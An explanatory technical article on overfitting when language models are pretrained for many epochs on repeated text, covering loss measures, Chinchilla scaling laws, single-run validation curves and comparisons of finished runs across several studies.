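# Overfitting when language models are pretrained for many epochs, and how to diagnose it

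## Training loss, validation loss and repeated data

Overfitting happens when a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to continue text from web pages, books and code, it occurs mainly when there is too little text for the length of the run and the model sees the same documents many times. For several years, most large models trained on their text roughly once, and overfitting was a minor concern. Computing power has since grown much faster than the supply of text, so repetition has become a practical concern.

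### What the loss measures

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, put a token at about 0.8 words in large samples of English. At every position in a text the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. The score at that position is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If p was 0.5 the score is 0.69, if p was 0.05 it is 3.0, and a model that was certain and right scores zero. The loss L is the average of these scores over all the tokens in some body of text:

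L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it), for t = 1 to T.

The loss, L, uses the natural logarithm, so it is measured in nats per token. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 3 nats per token gives a perplexity of about 20, which means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a 50,257-token vocabulary, the size used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), would have a loss of 10.8.

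Losses per token are not directly comparable between models with different vocabularies, since longer tokens are harder to predict. Some researchers therefore use bits per byte, which is the loss in nats per token divided by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes in a token. At about four bytes per token, a loss of 3 nats per token is roughly 1.1 bits per byte.

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and N is how many there are. At each training step, the software computes the loss on a batch of text, works out how a small change in each parameter would alter that loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Kaplan and colleagues leave the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) out of N, while other groups include them. The choice matters for small models but hardly at all for big ones. In the experiments in *What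 Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), embeddings made up 53% of the total in a model with 23 million other parameters and only 15% in one with 361 million other parameters.

The corpus contains U unique tokens, each counted once no matter how many times the model trains on it. An epoch is one pass over the corpus. With R repetitions after the first pass, the run lasts R + 1 epochs and processes D = U(1 + R) tokens. For example, training for 16 epochs on a corpus of 200 million tokens gives R = 15 and D = 3.2 billion. People often call both U and D "the amount of data", which is harmless in a one-epoch run, where they are equal, but causes a lot of confusion when data is repeated.

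Training loss is the average cross-entropy on the text a model trains on, and validation loss is the same average on text set aside before training. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, set aside 660 million of about 23 billion tokens, or 3%. Both portions should be drawn at random from the same source, or the difference between the losses will partly reflect a difference between the texts. The generalisation gap is validation loss minus training loss at the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters).

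### Why the first pass hides little

In a run that never repeats text, the ordinary training curve is already a fair guide to performance on unseen text. This comes from the order of events within a step. Suppose the run has made t − 1 updates and batch t is next. The software computes the loss on batch t with the current parameters, w(t−1), and records it. Only then does it update them. Those parameters depend on batches 1 to t − 1 and on nothing in batch t, which is therefore as new to the model as any validation text. In expectation,

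loss of w(t−1) on batch t = loss of w(t−1) on unseen text.

The loss on a single batch is a noisy estimate, so researchers smooth the curve over neighbouring batches. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) analysed smoothed training loss, which they described as an unbiased estimate of test loss because their runs used fewer tokens than the corpus contained. In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, Komatsuzaki (2019) concluded that a separate validation set is not crucial in one-epoch training, provided the training loss is averaged over only the last few batches. A longer average would include losses from earlier, usually weaker, versions of the model.

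The model can still memorise some of its data on the first pass. Scoring the first batch again at the end of the epoch would probably give a slightly lower loss than scoring fresh text, because the model has already been updated on that batch once. The training curve doesn't show this because, during the first epoch, it records each batch's loss only before the model is updated on it.

From the second pass onward, training loss tends to underestimate loss on unseen text. Every batch has already contributed an update that made its own tokens more probable, so the parameters are no longer independent of the text being scored. Further passes tend to lower training loss more. Komatsuzaki explains this in terms of sampling: training for ten epochs is roughly like training once on a shuffled pile of ten copies of the corpus, whereas fresh text would almost never contain the same passage ten times.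 Komatsuzaki takes this mismatch to be a primary cause of overfitting. It is also why Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) switched from training loss to loss on a held-out test set when they extended the work of Hoffmann and colleagues to repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*.

Some of what a model learns on later passes is general, such as a construction it had half learned or a fact that appears in many documents, and learning it lowers both training and validation loss. The model also learns details specific to one passage, such as the telephone number at the end of a press release. Fitting these details lowers only training loss, and it can raise the loss on other text, because any probability added to one continuation is taken from others. If the probability of the correct next token in unseen text drops from 0.2 to 0.1, the loss at that position rises by 0.69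 nats. Validation loss keeps falling as long as the reductions from general learning outweigh these increases.

### Underfitting, saturation and overfitting

The losses in this table are invented to show how training and validation loss can change when a model trains on one small corpus for 20 epochs. The last column describes how validation loss is moving at that point.

| Checkpoint (invented data) | Training loss | Validation loss | Gap | State |
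|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of epoch 1 | 3.90 | 3.96 | 0.06 | Underfitting |
| End of epoch 4 | 3.52 | 3.70 | 0.18 | Underfitting |
| End of epoch 8 | 3.28 | 3.61 | 0.33 | Underfitting, nearly over |
| End of epoch 12 | 3.05 | 3.61 | 0.56 | Saturation |
| End of epoch 20 | 2.60 | 3.78 | 1.18 | Overfitting |

While the model underfits, training and validation loss are both falling and more training helps. At saturation, validation loss is flat because the model is still learning its corpus, but this no longer improves its predictions on other text. Overfitting begins when fitting the training text more closely raises validation loss. In the example, validation loss rises by 0.17 nats between epochs 12 and 20. Perplexity rises from 37 to 44 on unseen text and falls from 21 to 13 on the training text. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found the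 same U-shaped validation curve in real runs of small models.

The gap column grows from the first row to the last. It nearly doubles between epochs 4 and 8, yet the model at epoch 8 is clearly better. A gap alone therefore doesn't establish overfitting in the sense above, although the word is often used more loosely. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls a large gap overfitting by itself.

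Kaplan and colleagues had data that show how far apart the two senses can be. They trained models of 300 million parameters on subsamples of different sizes and compared each with a run on unrestricted data. Test loss on a subsample typically followed the unrestricted run for a while and then split away from it. Measured by the distance between those two test curves, the harm from limited data was much smaller than the distance between test loss and training loss. Some algebra shows why. Write L(fresh) for the validation loss of the same model trained equally long on text that never repeats. Then

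gap = [validation loss − L(fresh)] + [L(fresh) − training loss].

The first bracket measures the loss added by having too little text. The second mostly measures how well the model has learned its own corpus, and it can become very large without making predictions on unseen text worse. L(fresh) is a demanding standard because a run's validation loss can be higher than L(fresh) while still improving. Such a run does worse than it would have without repeated text, but it is not yet overfitting.

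### The Chinchilla law

Researchers plan the size and length of a pretraining run with scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict loss from model size and data. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they built to test it:

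L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is not fully predictable from what came before it. A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters to represent the patterns in language, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. B/D^β is the loss added by training on too few tokens. Fitting the formula to finished runs gives the values of A, B, α, β and E.

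The original fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These constants are flawed because the optimiser stopped too early, and rounding them for publication made the fit worse. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

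With the corrected constants, a model of one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36, or about 2.53 nats. It is no accident that the second and third terms come out equal. Training costs about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so at a fixed budget a larger model means fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

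αA/N^α = βB/D^β

at the best division of the budget. As α and β are close to each other, the two terms should be about equal, and N and D should grow at about the same rate as the budget rises.

This is the source of the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is 20 for each of its parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues show that the faulty constants would have implied about 70, at odds with the other two methods in the original study, and that the corrected constants give about 20. Chai and Xiong get about 25 in their own one-epoch runs, so the ratio depends somewhat on the setup. It is also optimal only for training compute. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers deliberately train small models far past this ratio so that they are cheap to run.

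The formula measures data only by D, the total number of training tokens, so it predicts the same loss, 2.53, for twenty billion different tokens as for a corpus of two billion read ten times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that the formula assumes every training token is unique. This assumption enters through the third term, B/D^β, which Hoffmann and colleagues derived for a single pass over a finite sample. In a single pass, less text also means fewer updates, but a second epoch adds updates without adding new text. The formula also cannot describe overfitting, because B/D^β always falls as D rises, so more training always lowers the predicted loss.

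Once text repeats, "tokens per parameter" can also mean either tokens processed per parameter (D/N) or unique tokens per parameter (U/N), and readers need both to judge the risk of overfitting. For example, a model with 300 million parameters trained for 16 epochs on a corpus of 200 million tokens has a D/N of 10.7, about half the Chinchilla ratio, but a U/N of only 0.67.

### Why repetition matters now

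The assumption of unique tokens matched common practice when it was made. GPT had been trained for 100 epochs and BERT for 40 when Komatsuzaki argued in 2019 for collecting more text and training on it for only one epoch. By 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues wrote that most large language models had trained for a single epoch. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) still describes most pretraining as assuming a single pass.

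Single-epoch pretraining was never quite strict. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, which included 3.4 passes through Wikipedia and 1.24 through the main web collection, but only 13% of the code. Developers repeat the text they value most, so a run that averages one epoch can include several epochs of a small source.

Pretraining compute is now growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of pretraining compute at fourfold a year and that of web text at 3% a year. Both figures are rough. *Trends in AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives fivefold a year since 2020 for the training compute of frontier language models, with a 90% interval of four to six. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web grows by between 0 and 10% a year. Compute grows much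 faster than text anywhere within these ranges. If compute quadruples every year and developers follow the Chinchilla rule, parameters and tokens should each double every year. After five years, a run would need 32 times as many tokens, while text growing at 3% a year would have increased by a factor of 1.16. A developer who already uses all the available text would then have to train on each token about 28 times, unless the extra compute is used for something else.

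Villalobos and colleagues forecast that, if trends continued, training sets would reach the size of the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Their estimate of the stock allows for repetition by a factor of up to five, so developers who trained for a single pass would run out earlier. It also adjusts for quality, since they judge that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth training on.

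Many corpora are already too small to train a capable model without repeating text. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that 100 million tokens is a realistic amount of filtered web text for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of five million parameters, and training a more capable one requires repeating the text. A few epochs did little harm in their experiments, but with many more, the validation loss of some runs began to rise.

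## The two curves within a single training run

The most direct way to see overfitting is to train one model for many epochs and record its training and validation losses. At regular intervals, the training program computes the validation loss on held-out text using the current parameters. A single run therefore gives a whole validation curve, and its lowest point marks the best epoch for that model on that corpus.

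### An 85-million-parameter model on FineWeb

Yang and colleagues produced the most systematic set of such curves. They trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on subsets of FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web text, and set aside 10 million tokens for validation. They kept the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, constant for the whole run. They used nothing to limit overfitting, not even the common methods of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, and dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step.

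Yang and colleagues' main model has 12 layers and 85 million parameters, not counting about 77 million in the embeddings and the output layer. They trained it on ten corpora of 10 to 100 million tokens, for about 8,000 updates each. Every run processed roughly a billion tokens, or 101 epochs of the smallest corpus and 11 of the largest.

Training loss kept falling while validation loss fell and then rose. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared separate runs of increasing length. The best epoch in the FineWeb runs was about 14 on 10 million tokens and about 9 on 100 million.

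The model's validation loss began to rise after fewer passes over the larger corpus, but after more than six times as many updates. Each update uses 131,072 tokens, so one pass over 10 million tokens takes only 76 updates, and 14 passes take about 1,070. On 100 million tokens, 9 passes take about 6,900 updates. A model probably needs some minimum number of updates to learn even the most common patterns of a language, and at 76 updates per pass, reaching that minimum takes many passes. Studies disagree about whether models can generally make fewer or more passes over a larger corpus before overfitting. The fitted effect here is weak, with the best epoch falling as U^−0.16, or by a factor of 1.4 for ten times the text.

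The amount of text, U, has a much stronger effect on the minimum loss itself. Yang and colleagues put the floor on this loss, the counterpart of E in the Chinchilla law, at 1.25 nats. The part of the minimum loss above that floor falls as U^−0.169, so ten times as much text reduces that part by about a third.

### Larger models overfit sooner

To see what model size does, Yang and colleagues fixed the corpus at 100 million tokens and trained 18 models of 11 million to 680 million parameters for 40 epochs each. The best epoch fell from 21 for the smallest model to 6 for the largest. The fitted rule is

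best epoch ∝ N^−0.314,

which means that doubling the parameters cuts the best epoch by about a fifth, and ten times the parameters cuts it by half. Chai and Xiong found the same direction in finished runs on a billion tokens: a 511-million-parameter model did best at about 5.8 epochs, while models of 14, 31 and 59 million showed no clear upturn by 64.

Yet the larger models generally reached a slightly lower minimum loss. The loss above the floor falls as N^−0.024, so increasing the parameter count N tenfold reduces it by only about 5%. Two models with 170 million parameters had minima of 3.92 and 3.86 nats. Extrapolating from these with the fitted rule gives roughly 4.1 nats for the smallest model and 3.8 for the largest.

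A model that overfits sooner can still be the better model. The epoch at which the curve turns shows how quickly a model uses up what it can learn from its corpus, while the height of the curve at that point shows how well the model predicts new text. A large model learns more on every pass, both general patterns and details specific to one document, so it gets through the general patterns in fewer passes and then has mostly details left to learn. If training stops at epoch 6, the 680-million-parameter model predicts unseen text better than the 11-million-parameter model ever does, even with 21 epochs.

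Models of different sizes can need different epoch counts. A developer who finds that epoch 21 is best for an 11-million-parameter pilot and uses the same epoch count for the 680-million-parameter model, whose best epoch is 6, will train the larger model for 15 epochs too many. Even if it stops at epoch 6, the larger model needs about 18 times as much arithmetic as the small one needs to reach epoch 21, because each token takes 64 times as much.

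Kim and colleagues found evidence that larger models are not always better, even when training is stopped in time. With ordinary weight decay, validation loss eventually rose with model size even when every model trained for only four epochs. Training loss fell as the models grew, which points to overfitting. Whether a larger model helps on a small corpus therefore depends on the training recipe as well as on when the run stops.

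A model's shape also affects how low its loss will go. The two models with 170 million parameters differ only in their proportions. The one with 6 wide layers has a loss of 3.92, and the one with 24 narrower layers has a loss of 3.86. By the fitted rule, the first model would have to be about two and a half times larger to lower its loss by the same 0.06 nats. The best epoch depends much less on shape. N is proportional to the number of layers times the square of their width, so if the best epoch depended only on N, the exponent for width would be twice the exponent for depth. The fitted exponents are close to that ratio, at 0.608 for width and 0.336 for depth. Parameter count is therefore a good guide to when a model in this family will start to overfit, but a rougher guide to how low its loss will go.

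### Two more baselines

Two other groups published long single-run curves in 2026 as baselines for experiments on corrupting or rearranging the training text. Their baselines are nearly unregularised, but both use some weight decay.

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens of filtered English web text for 100 epochs. The weight decay was 0.033, a third of the usual setting. Validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose for the remaining 84 epochs. Evaluations were four epochs apart, so the true minimum could lie anywhere between epochs 12 and 20.

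Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, used far less text, with 7.4 million tokens of Korean web pages for training and another half a million for validation. They trained for 32 epochs with the usual weight decay of 0.1 and a constant learning rate. The validation loss of a 134-million-parameter model fell to 4.97 nats at epoch 5.3 and then climbed to 7.80. For a 336-million-parameter model, it fell to 4.89 at epoch 4.7 and then climbed to 7.61.

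A rise of 2.7 to 2.8 nats is very large. It takes the larger model's perplexity from about 130 to about 2,000. Shin and Kim measured the entropy of single Korean tokens at 11.65 bits, or 8.1 nats, which is roughly the loss of a model that ignores the context and assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. On unseen text, the 134-million-parameter model's loss was 3.1 nats below that level at its best epoch but only 0.3 below it by epoch 32, so the model had lost about nine tenths of the benefit of reading the context.

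### How the loss can rise so far

Validation loss can climb this steeply because cross-entropy has no upper limit. When new text begins like a passage in the training corpus but continues differently, a model that has memorised the passage may give the correct token a probability of 0.001, a loss of 6.9 nats, or 0.0001, a loss of 9.2. A model that spreads its probability over more tokens would usually have a lower loss there.

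Shin and Kim show this clearly in an experiment with artificial text. They generated the text from a Markov chain, a random process in which each token depends only on the one before it, with 1,024 possible tokens and fixed probabilities. Because they knew these probabilities exactly, they could calculate the lowest average loss that any model can achieve on new text, which nobody knows for real text. That minimum was 5.02 nats for one version of the chain.

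They trained a model of 272 million parameters on 2 million of these tokens for about 65 epochs. Its training loss ended at 0.30, far below the limit of 5.02. Because the process is random, even perfect knowledge of it could not produce a loss that low, so the model must have memorised the training sequence. When they tested it on 50-token training passages, it reproduced 55% of them word for word. Validation loss fell to about 5.3, close to the limit, then rose to about 10 by the end of training. This is worse than the 6.9 that a model would score by giving all 1,024 tokens equal probability, because the overfitted model made confident predictions that were wrong.

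Shin and Kim also trained the same model, with the same optimiser and number of updates, on 140 million tokens from the same chain, so that the run hardly repeated any data. Validation loss then never rose more than 0.004 nats above its minimum, which is good evidence that the repetition caused the rise.

The height of the climb also depends on the text. In runs of a fixed number of updates (about 22 epochs on the Korean web text), the 336-million-parameter model's validation loss rose by about 2.5 nats after its minimum on that text, but by only 0.16 nats on census records in a rigid computer format. Guesses based on memory raise the loss less when most records look alike. The baseline's validation loss reached its minimum within the first eight epochs on all ten real corpora tested.

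### The cases side by side

Only Yang and colleagues exclude embeddings from N, so the table gives parameter counts without embeddings for all models, calculated from their published dimensions. The table omits losses because the three groups use different vocabularies.

| Runs | N, without embeddings | U | U/N | Best epoch | Updates by then | D/N by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, smallest corpus | 85M | 10M | 0.12 | 14 | 1,070 | 1.6 |
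| Yang and colleagues, largest corpus | 85M | 100M | 1.2 | 9 | 6,900 | 11 |
| Yang and colleagues, smallest model | 11M | 100M | 9 | 21 | 16,000 | about 200 |
| Yang and colleagues, largest model | 680M | 100M | 0.15 | 6 | 4,600 | 0.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | about 70M | 75M | 1.1 | 16 | 1,150 | 17 |
| Shin and Kim, smaller model | about 85M | 7.4M | 0.09 | 5.3 | 2,400 | 0.5 |
| Shin and Kim, larger model | about 270M | 7.4M | 0.03 | 4.7 | 2,100 | 0.1 |

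The number of unique tokens per parameter, U/N, does not by itself determine when overfitting begins. The 85-million-parameter model on 10 million tokens and the 680-million-parameter model on 100 million come from the same study and were trained with nearly the same recipe. Their ratios are also close, at 0.12 and 0.15, but their best epochs are 14 and 6.

Differences between studies are just as large. Excluding embeddings, Shin and Kim's smaller model is the same size as the main model of Yang and colleagues, and its corpus is only slightly smaller than the 10-million-token one. Yet Shin and Kim's model overfits after 5 epochs instead of 14. One plausible cause is the batch size. Shin and Kim use 16,384 tokens per update, an eighth as many, so each pass over their corpus makes about 450 updates instead of 76 and can train the model further. But the language, vocabulary, learning rate and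 weight decay also differ, and nobody has varied them one at a time. The best epoch in one of these papers is therefore a poor guide to another group's run, even at the same N and U.

Staying under the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter does not prevent overfitting when the corpus is small. As the last column shows, validation loss began to rise before the run reached that ratio in every row but one.

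### Small models and few seeds

All of these models are small by current standards, and a run that processes only a billion tokens is very short. The best-known single-run curve for a large model comes from an older paper, *Galactica* (2022), which describes a family of language models for science trained on several passes over one corpus. Validation loss fell through four epochs at every model size. At the start of the fifth, the largest model's loss (120 billion parameters) rose on every source of text, and the developers stopped the run there.

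That may have been a mistake. The 30-billion and 120-billion-parameter models had already shown plateaus or rises in earlier epochs, each followed by a further fall. Muennighoff and colleagues later saw small jumps in validation loss as their own models entered a new epoch, for example at the third and fourth epochs of a seven-epoch run with 8.7 billion parameters. The loss then kept falling, and they suggest that the Galactica run would have recovered too. Some of the fluctuation in their largest runs probably came from measuring validation loss on too few tokens. *Galactica* is weak evidence that a model of that size begins to overfit at epoch five, because the curve ends too early to show whether the rise would have lasted.

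In smaller models too, validation loss can stop improving before it reaches its minimum. Shin and Kim simulated early stopping on 174 of their runs. Stopping at the first evaluation without an improvement missed the true minimum in 79 runs, by up to 0.65 nats. Waiting for five such evaluations in a row missed it in only two, by at most 0.01 nats. Most of the 79 were runs with deliberately corrupted input, whose loss falls more slowly.

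Few of the curves have been repeated with a different random seed, which sets the starting parameters and usually the order of the text. Yang and colleagues made one run for each of the 18 models, and averaged two runs at each corpus size. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the seed moved the loss by about 0.02 nats in their experiments. If that applies here, the difference of roughly 0.27 nats between the smallest and largest models is much larger than the seed's effect, but the order of two models close in size could change with a different seed.

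On tiny corpora the noise can be worse. Shin and Kim trained the 336-million-parameter model on Korean text with three seeds, and the minima were 4.86, 5.01 and 4.87. In their 32-epoch runs, which used one seed per model, the two models' minima differ by only 0.08 nats, so those runs are not enough to tell whether the larger model is better when stopped in time. The later rise is much clearer, since all three seeds ended their 22 epochs between 7.29 and 7.53.

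### Losses in the middle of a run

A constant learning rate makes it easy to compare checkpoints within one run, but the updates stay large, so the parameters at every checkpoint are still jumping around a good solution instead of settling into it. Developers usually finish a run by annealing, which means lowering the learning rate towards zero, and the loss typically drops as they do.

Constant-rate curves may rank models incorrectly because the drop from annealing varies between models. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) annealed models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters from many points in training. The drop was larger for bigger models, for higher learning rates and later in the run. Comparing unannealed checkpoints therefore tends to understate the advantage of a bigger model, and the small gains from size that Yang and colleagues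 measured may be too low for that reason. However, Ajroldi and colleagues studied single-epoch training, and annealing on text the model has already seen many times could work differently.

The little evidence on repeated text suggests that annealing gives a modest gain. Chen and colleagues went back to their best checkpoint, at epoch 16, and annealed for about three more epochs, which lowered validation loss from 4.015 to 4.000. They didn't try an earlier checkpoint, which might have done better because the model would have finished with fewer passes over the corpus.

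Annealing the learning rate doesn't eliminate the overfitting, though. Shin and Kim repeated their 22-epoch runs with a learning rate that fell gradually to a tenth of its peak. The rise in validation loss after its minimum shrank from 2.46 to 2.18 nats on Korean text and from 2.81 to 2.62 on Japanese, so the constant learning rate accounts for only a small part of the rise.

The learning rate schedule can, however, change when validation loss starts to rise. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated one specialised source within a larger mixture of fresh web text and varied when the learning rate began to fall. The earlier the decay began, the fewer repetitions it took for validation loss on that source to rise. A constant rate allowed the most repetitions. They suggest that small updates let the model fit repeated passages more closely,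 while large updates add noise that interferes with memorisation. If the same holds when the whole corpus is repeated, the best epoch on a constant-rate curve is too late a stopping point for a run that spends much of its length decaying the learning rate.

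## Comparing finished runs with different epochs and parameters

Several groups train a separate model for each epoch count, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, and compare only the final validation losses. This avoids comparing checkpoints whose learning rate has not yet annealed.

### One curve or many runs

Most of these studies use a cosine schedule. After any warm-up, the learning rate at step t of a run of T steps is

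learning rate = minimum + ½ (peak − minimum)(1 + cos(πt/T)).

Since the formula contains t/T, the planned length of a run affects the learning rate at every step. If the minimum learning rate is zero, then after eight passes over the same text, a run planned for 64 epochs still has a learning rate at 96% of its peak, while a run planned for 8 epochs has finished with a learning rate of zero.

If validation loss rises after epoch 8 on a single run's curve, the model has become worse since that epoch. A rise after 8 epochs in a comparison of finished runs means instead that a run planned for 16 epochs ends with a worse model than one planned for 8, even though both had time to anneal. The final losses don't show when the longer run began to overfit, and its validation loss may even have been falling at the end, as the learning rate came down.

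Training separate models for 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 epochs takes 126 epochs in all, about twice as many as a single 64-epoch run. To limit compute, researchers space their epoch counts widely, often by factors of two. If 16 is the best value on such a grid, they can conclude only that the true best probably lies between 8 and 32.

Each run's final loss also varies independently by chance. Kim and colleagues trained five models of 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens with different seeds, and their final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats, so two runs with identical settings would typically differ by about 0.01 nats.

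### Less text for the same compute

Later studies usually start from the work of Muennighoff and colleagues, released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, mostly on C4, a collection of filtered web text. Each model had its own cosine learning-rate schedule, which ended at a tenth of the peak rate. They reshuffled the corpus after every epoch and did not use early stopping, so that the final losses would show the full extent of any overfitting.

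One set of experiments held compute fixed and reduced the amount of unique text. Eight runs each trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model on a total of 178 billion tokens. In the first run every token was new, and in the last the model read the same 4 billion tokens 44 times. Other runs reduced the unique text in the same way for a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on 55 billion tokens and a 4.2-billion-parameter model trained on 84 billion.

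The largest model's final loss was only 0.5% higher with four epochs than with one. The difference is about 0.01 nats, and changing the seed can shift a small model's loss by at least that much. A few epochs also made little difference at the other two model sizes and on OSCAR, a noisier web collection. Even if the difference is real, it means that the model did slightly worse than one trained on four times as much unique text, not that it overfit.

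In the 44-epoch runs, validation loss began to rise partway through training, and the models ended far worse than the others. They also had the lowest training loss, so ranking the models by training loss would have put the worst ones first.

This design can't separate the effect of many epochs from the effect of a corpus that is small for the model. Each model processed about 20 tokens per parameter, so the number of unique tokens per parameter was about 20 divided by the number of epochs. The four-epoch runs had about five unique tokens per parameter, and the 44-epoch runs had less than 0.5. The result supports the claim that four epochs are nearly harmless at about five unique tokens per parameter, but not that they are harmless for any model on any corpus.

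### The best model for 100 million tokens

In a second set of experiments, Muennighoff and colleagues trained 93 models on the same 100 million tokens, varying both epochs and parameters. By the Chinchilla rule, the best model for one pass over that much text has about 7 million parameters. That model ended with a loss of 8.10, or a perplexity of about 3,300. The best of the 93 had 146 million parameters, trained for 59 epochs and reached a loss of 3.72, or a perplexity of about 41.

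Much of that improvement probably comes from simply training for longer, since a single pass over 100 million tokens allows very few updates. The better model has about 21 times as many parameters and processed 59 times as many tokens, so training it took about 1,200 times as much computation. More text also lowered the best loss, from 3.26 with 400 million tokens to 2.86 with 1.5 billion.

Going beyond the best combination in either direction raised the loss, but the minimum was fairly flat. For the 146-million-parameter model, the final losses of runs between 27 and 1,740 epochs differed by at most about 0.4 nats, much less than the 2.7-nat rise that Shin and Kim saw within 32 epochs on Korean text.

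Web text contains many near-copies of the same passages, so even a single epoch may include some repetition. To see whether this affected the result, the group removed duplicates from C4 and trained the 146-million-parameter model on 100 million of the remaining tokens. The test loss was higher, partly because the test text still contained common repeated passages, but 59 epochs remained the best of the values tried.

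A developer with a fixed compute budget also has to choose between a larger model and more epochs. With 25 billion unique tokens, the group compared two models that used the same compute. The model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs and reached a final loss of 2.376 nats, while the model with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs and reached 2.359. The smaller model's loss was only 0.017 nats lower, and each model was trained once, so this is modest evidence for putting extra compute into more epochs before more parameters.

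Some of their evidence that too many parameters do harm comes from training without repeated text, so it can't show overfitting through repetition. In one comparison, they trained models on 100 million tokens for a single epoch, and those with more than 2 billion parameters ended with clearly higher losses than those with 200 million to 1 billion. Poor settings for such a short run are a more likely cause. The group also suspected its hyperparameters, although another method of choosing them made the losses worse.

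### A second descent

As the number of epochs increases, final loss can rise and then fall again. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of 14, 44 and 83 million parameters on 100 million tokens, the final loss of all three rose at 200 epochs and fell again in longer runs. Researchers call this epoch-wise double descent because the loss descends twice as training gets longer.

Loss can fall again after rising, so a rule that treats a rise as permanent can be wrong. This second descent also makes formulas harder to fit, and the group left most runs that showed it out of its own fit. However, training long enough to reach it did not produce the best model. Of the 93 models trained on 100 million tokens, the one with the lowest loss stopped at 59 epochs, and the second descent began only after 200.

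The single-run curves from Yang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Shin and Kim could not have shown the effect, since none goes much beyond 100 epochs. All the evidence here for the effect in language models comes from finished runs with annealed learning rates, so it doesn't show whether one long run at a constant rate would recover in the same way.

### Parameters matter more than arithmetic

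In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied repetition in a different kind of model, T5, in which an encoder reads a passage with some pieces missing and a decoder fills them in. They measured the percentage of hidden tokens in C4 validation text that the model predicted correctly, so higher numbers are better and can't be converted into nats.

In the main comparison, every model processed about 34 billion tokens. The training text was either 34 billion tokens without repetition, 537 million tokens repeated 64 times, or 134 million repeated 256 times. The smallest model, T5-Base, reached 64.6% accuracy without repetition and 61.7% with 256 epochs. Xue and colleagues call this shortfall multi-epoch degradation. But the 256-epoch run saturated rather than overfit, because its accuracy levelled off below that of the run without repetition and never fell during training.

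Larger models degraded more. T5-XL, with 2.8 billion parameters, did worse when trained on 134 million tokens than T5-Large, with 784 million parameters, did when trained on 537 million tokens. Both the model and the corpus differ, so this comparison alone shows only that four times the text helped more than three and a half times the parameters.

A larger model has more parameters and also does more arithmetic on each token. Xue and colleagues separated the two. They used each layer twice to halve the parameters without changing the arithmetic. They doubled the parameters, with similar arithmetic, by using a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain many alternative subnetworks and each token passes through only a few. Repeating the data harmed the model with half the parameters less, while the mixture of experts overfitted badly.

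Increasing the computation to two and four times the original, while holding the parameters roughly constant, did not clearly increase the damage from repetition. A mixture of experts with 701 million parameters followed almost the same overfitting curve as the 784-million-parameter T5-Large, with only 39% of the computation. The capacity to store details of the corpus seems to affect overfitting more than the amount of computation per token, at least in this family of models.

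Higher-quality text did not prevent the harm from repetition. A model trained repeatedly on 134 million tokens of Wikipedia lost about as much performance on a later question-answering test as one trained repeatedly on the same amount of C4. Removing duplicates also left the best epoch unchanged. Together, these results suggest that neither low-quality text nor undetected duplicates explain the harm.

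### The standard recipe on 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues studied the case where a developer has only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on text from DCLM, another filtered web collection. Their standard recipe uses the usual weight decay of 0.1 and a cosine schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero. They reported losses only from runs that had finished annealing.

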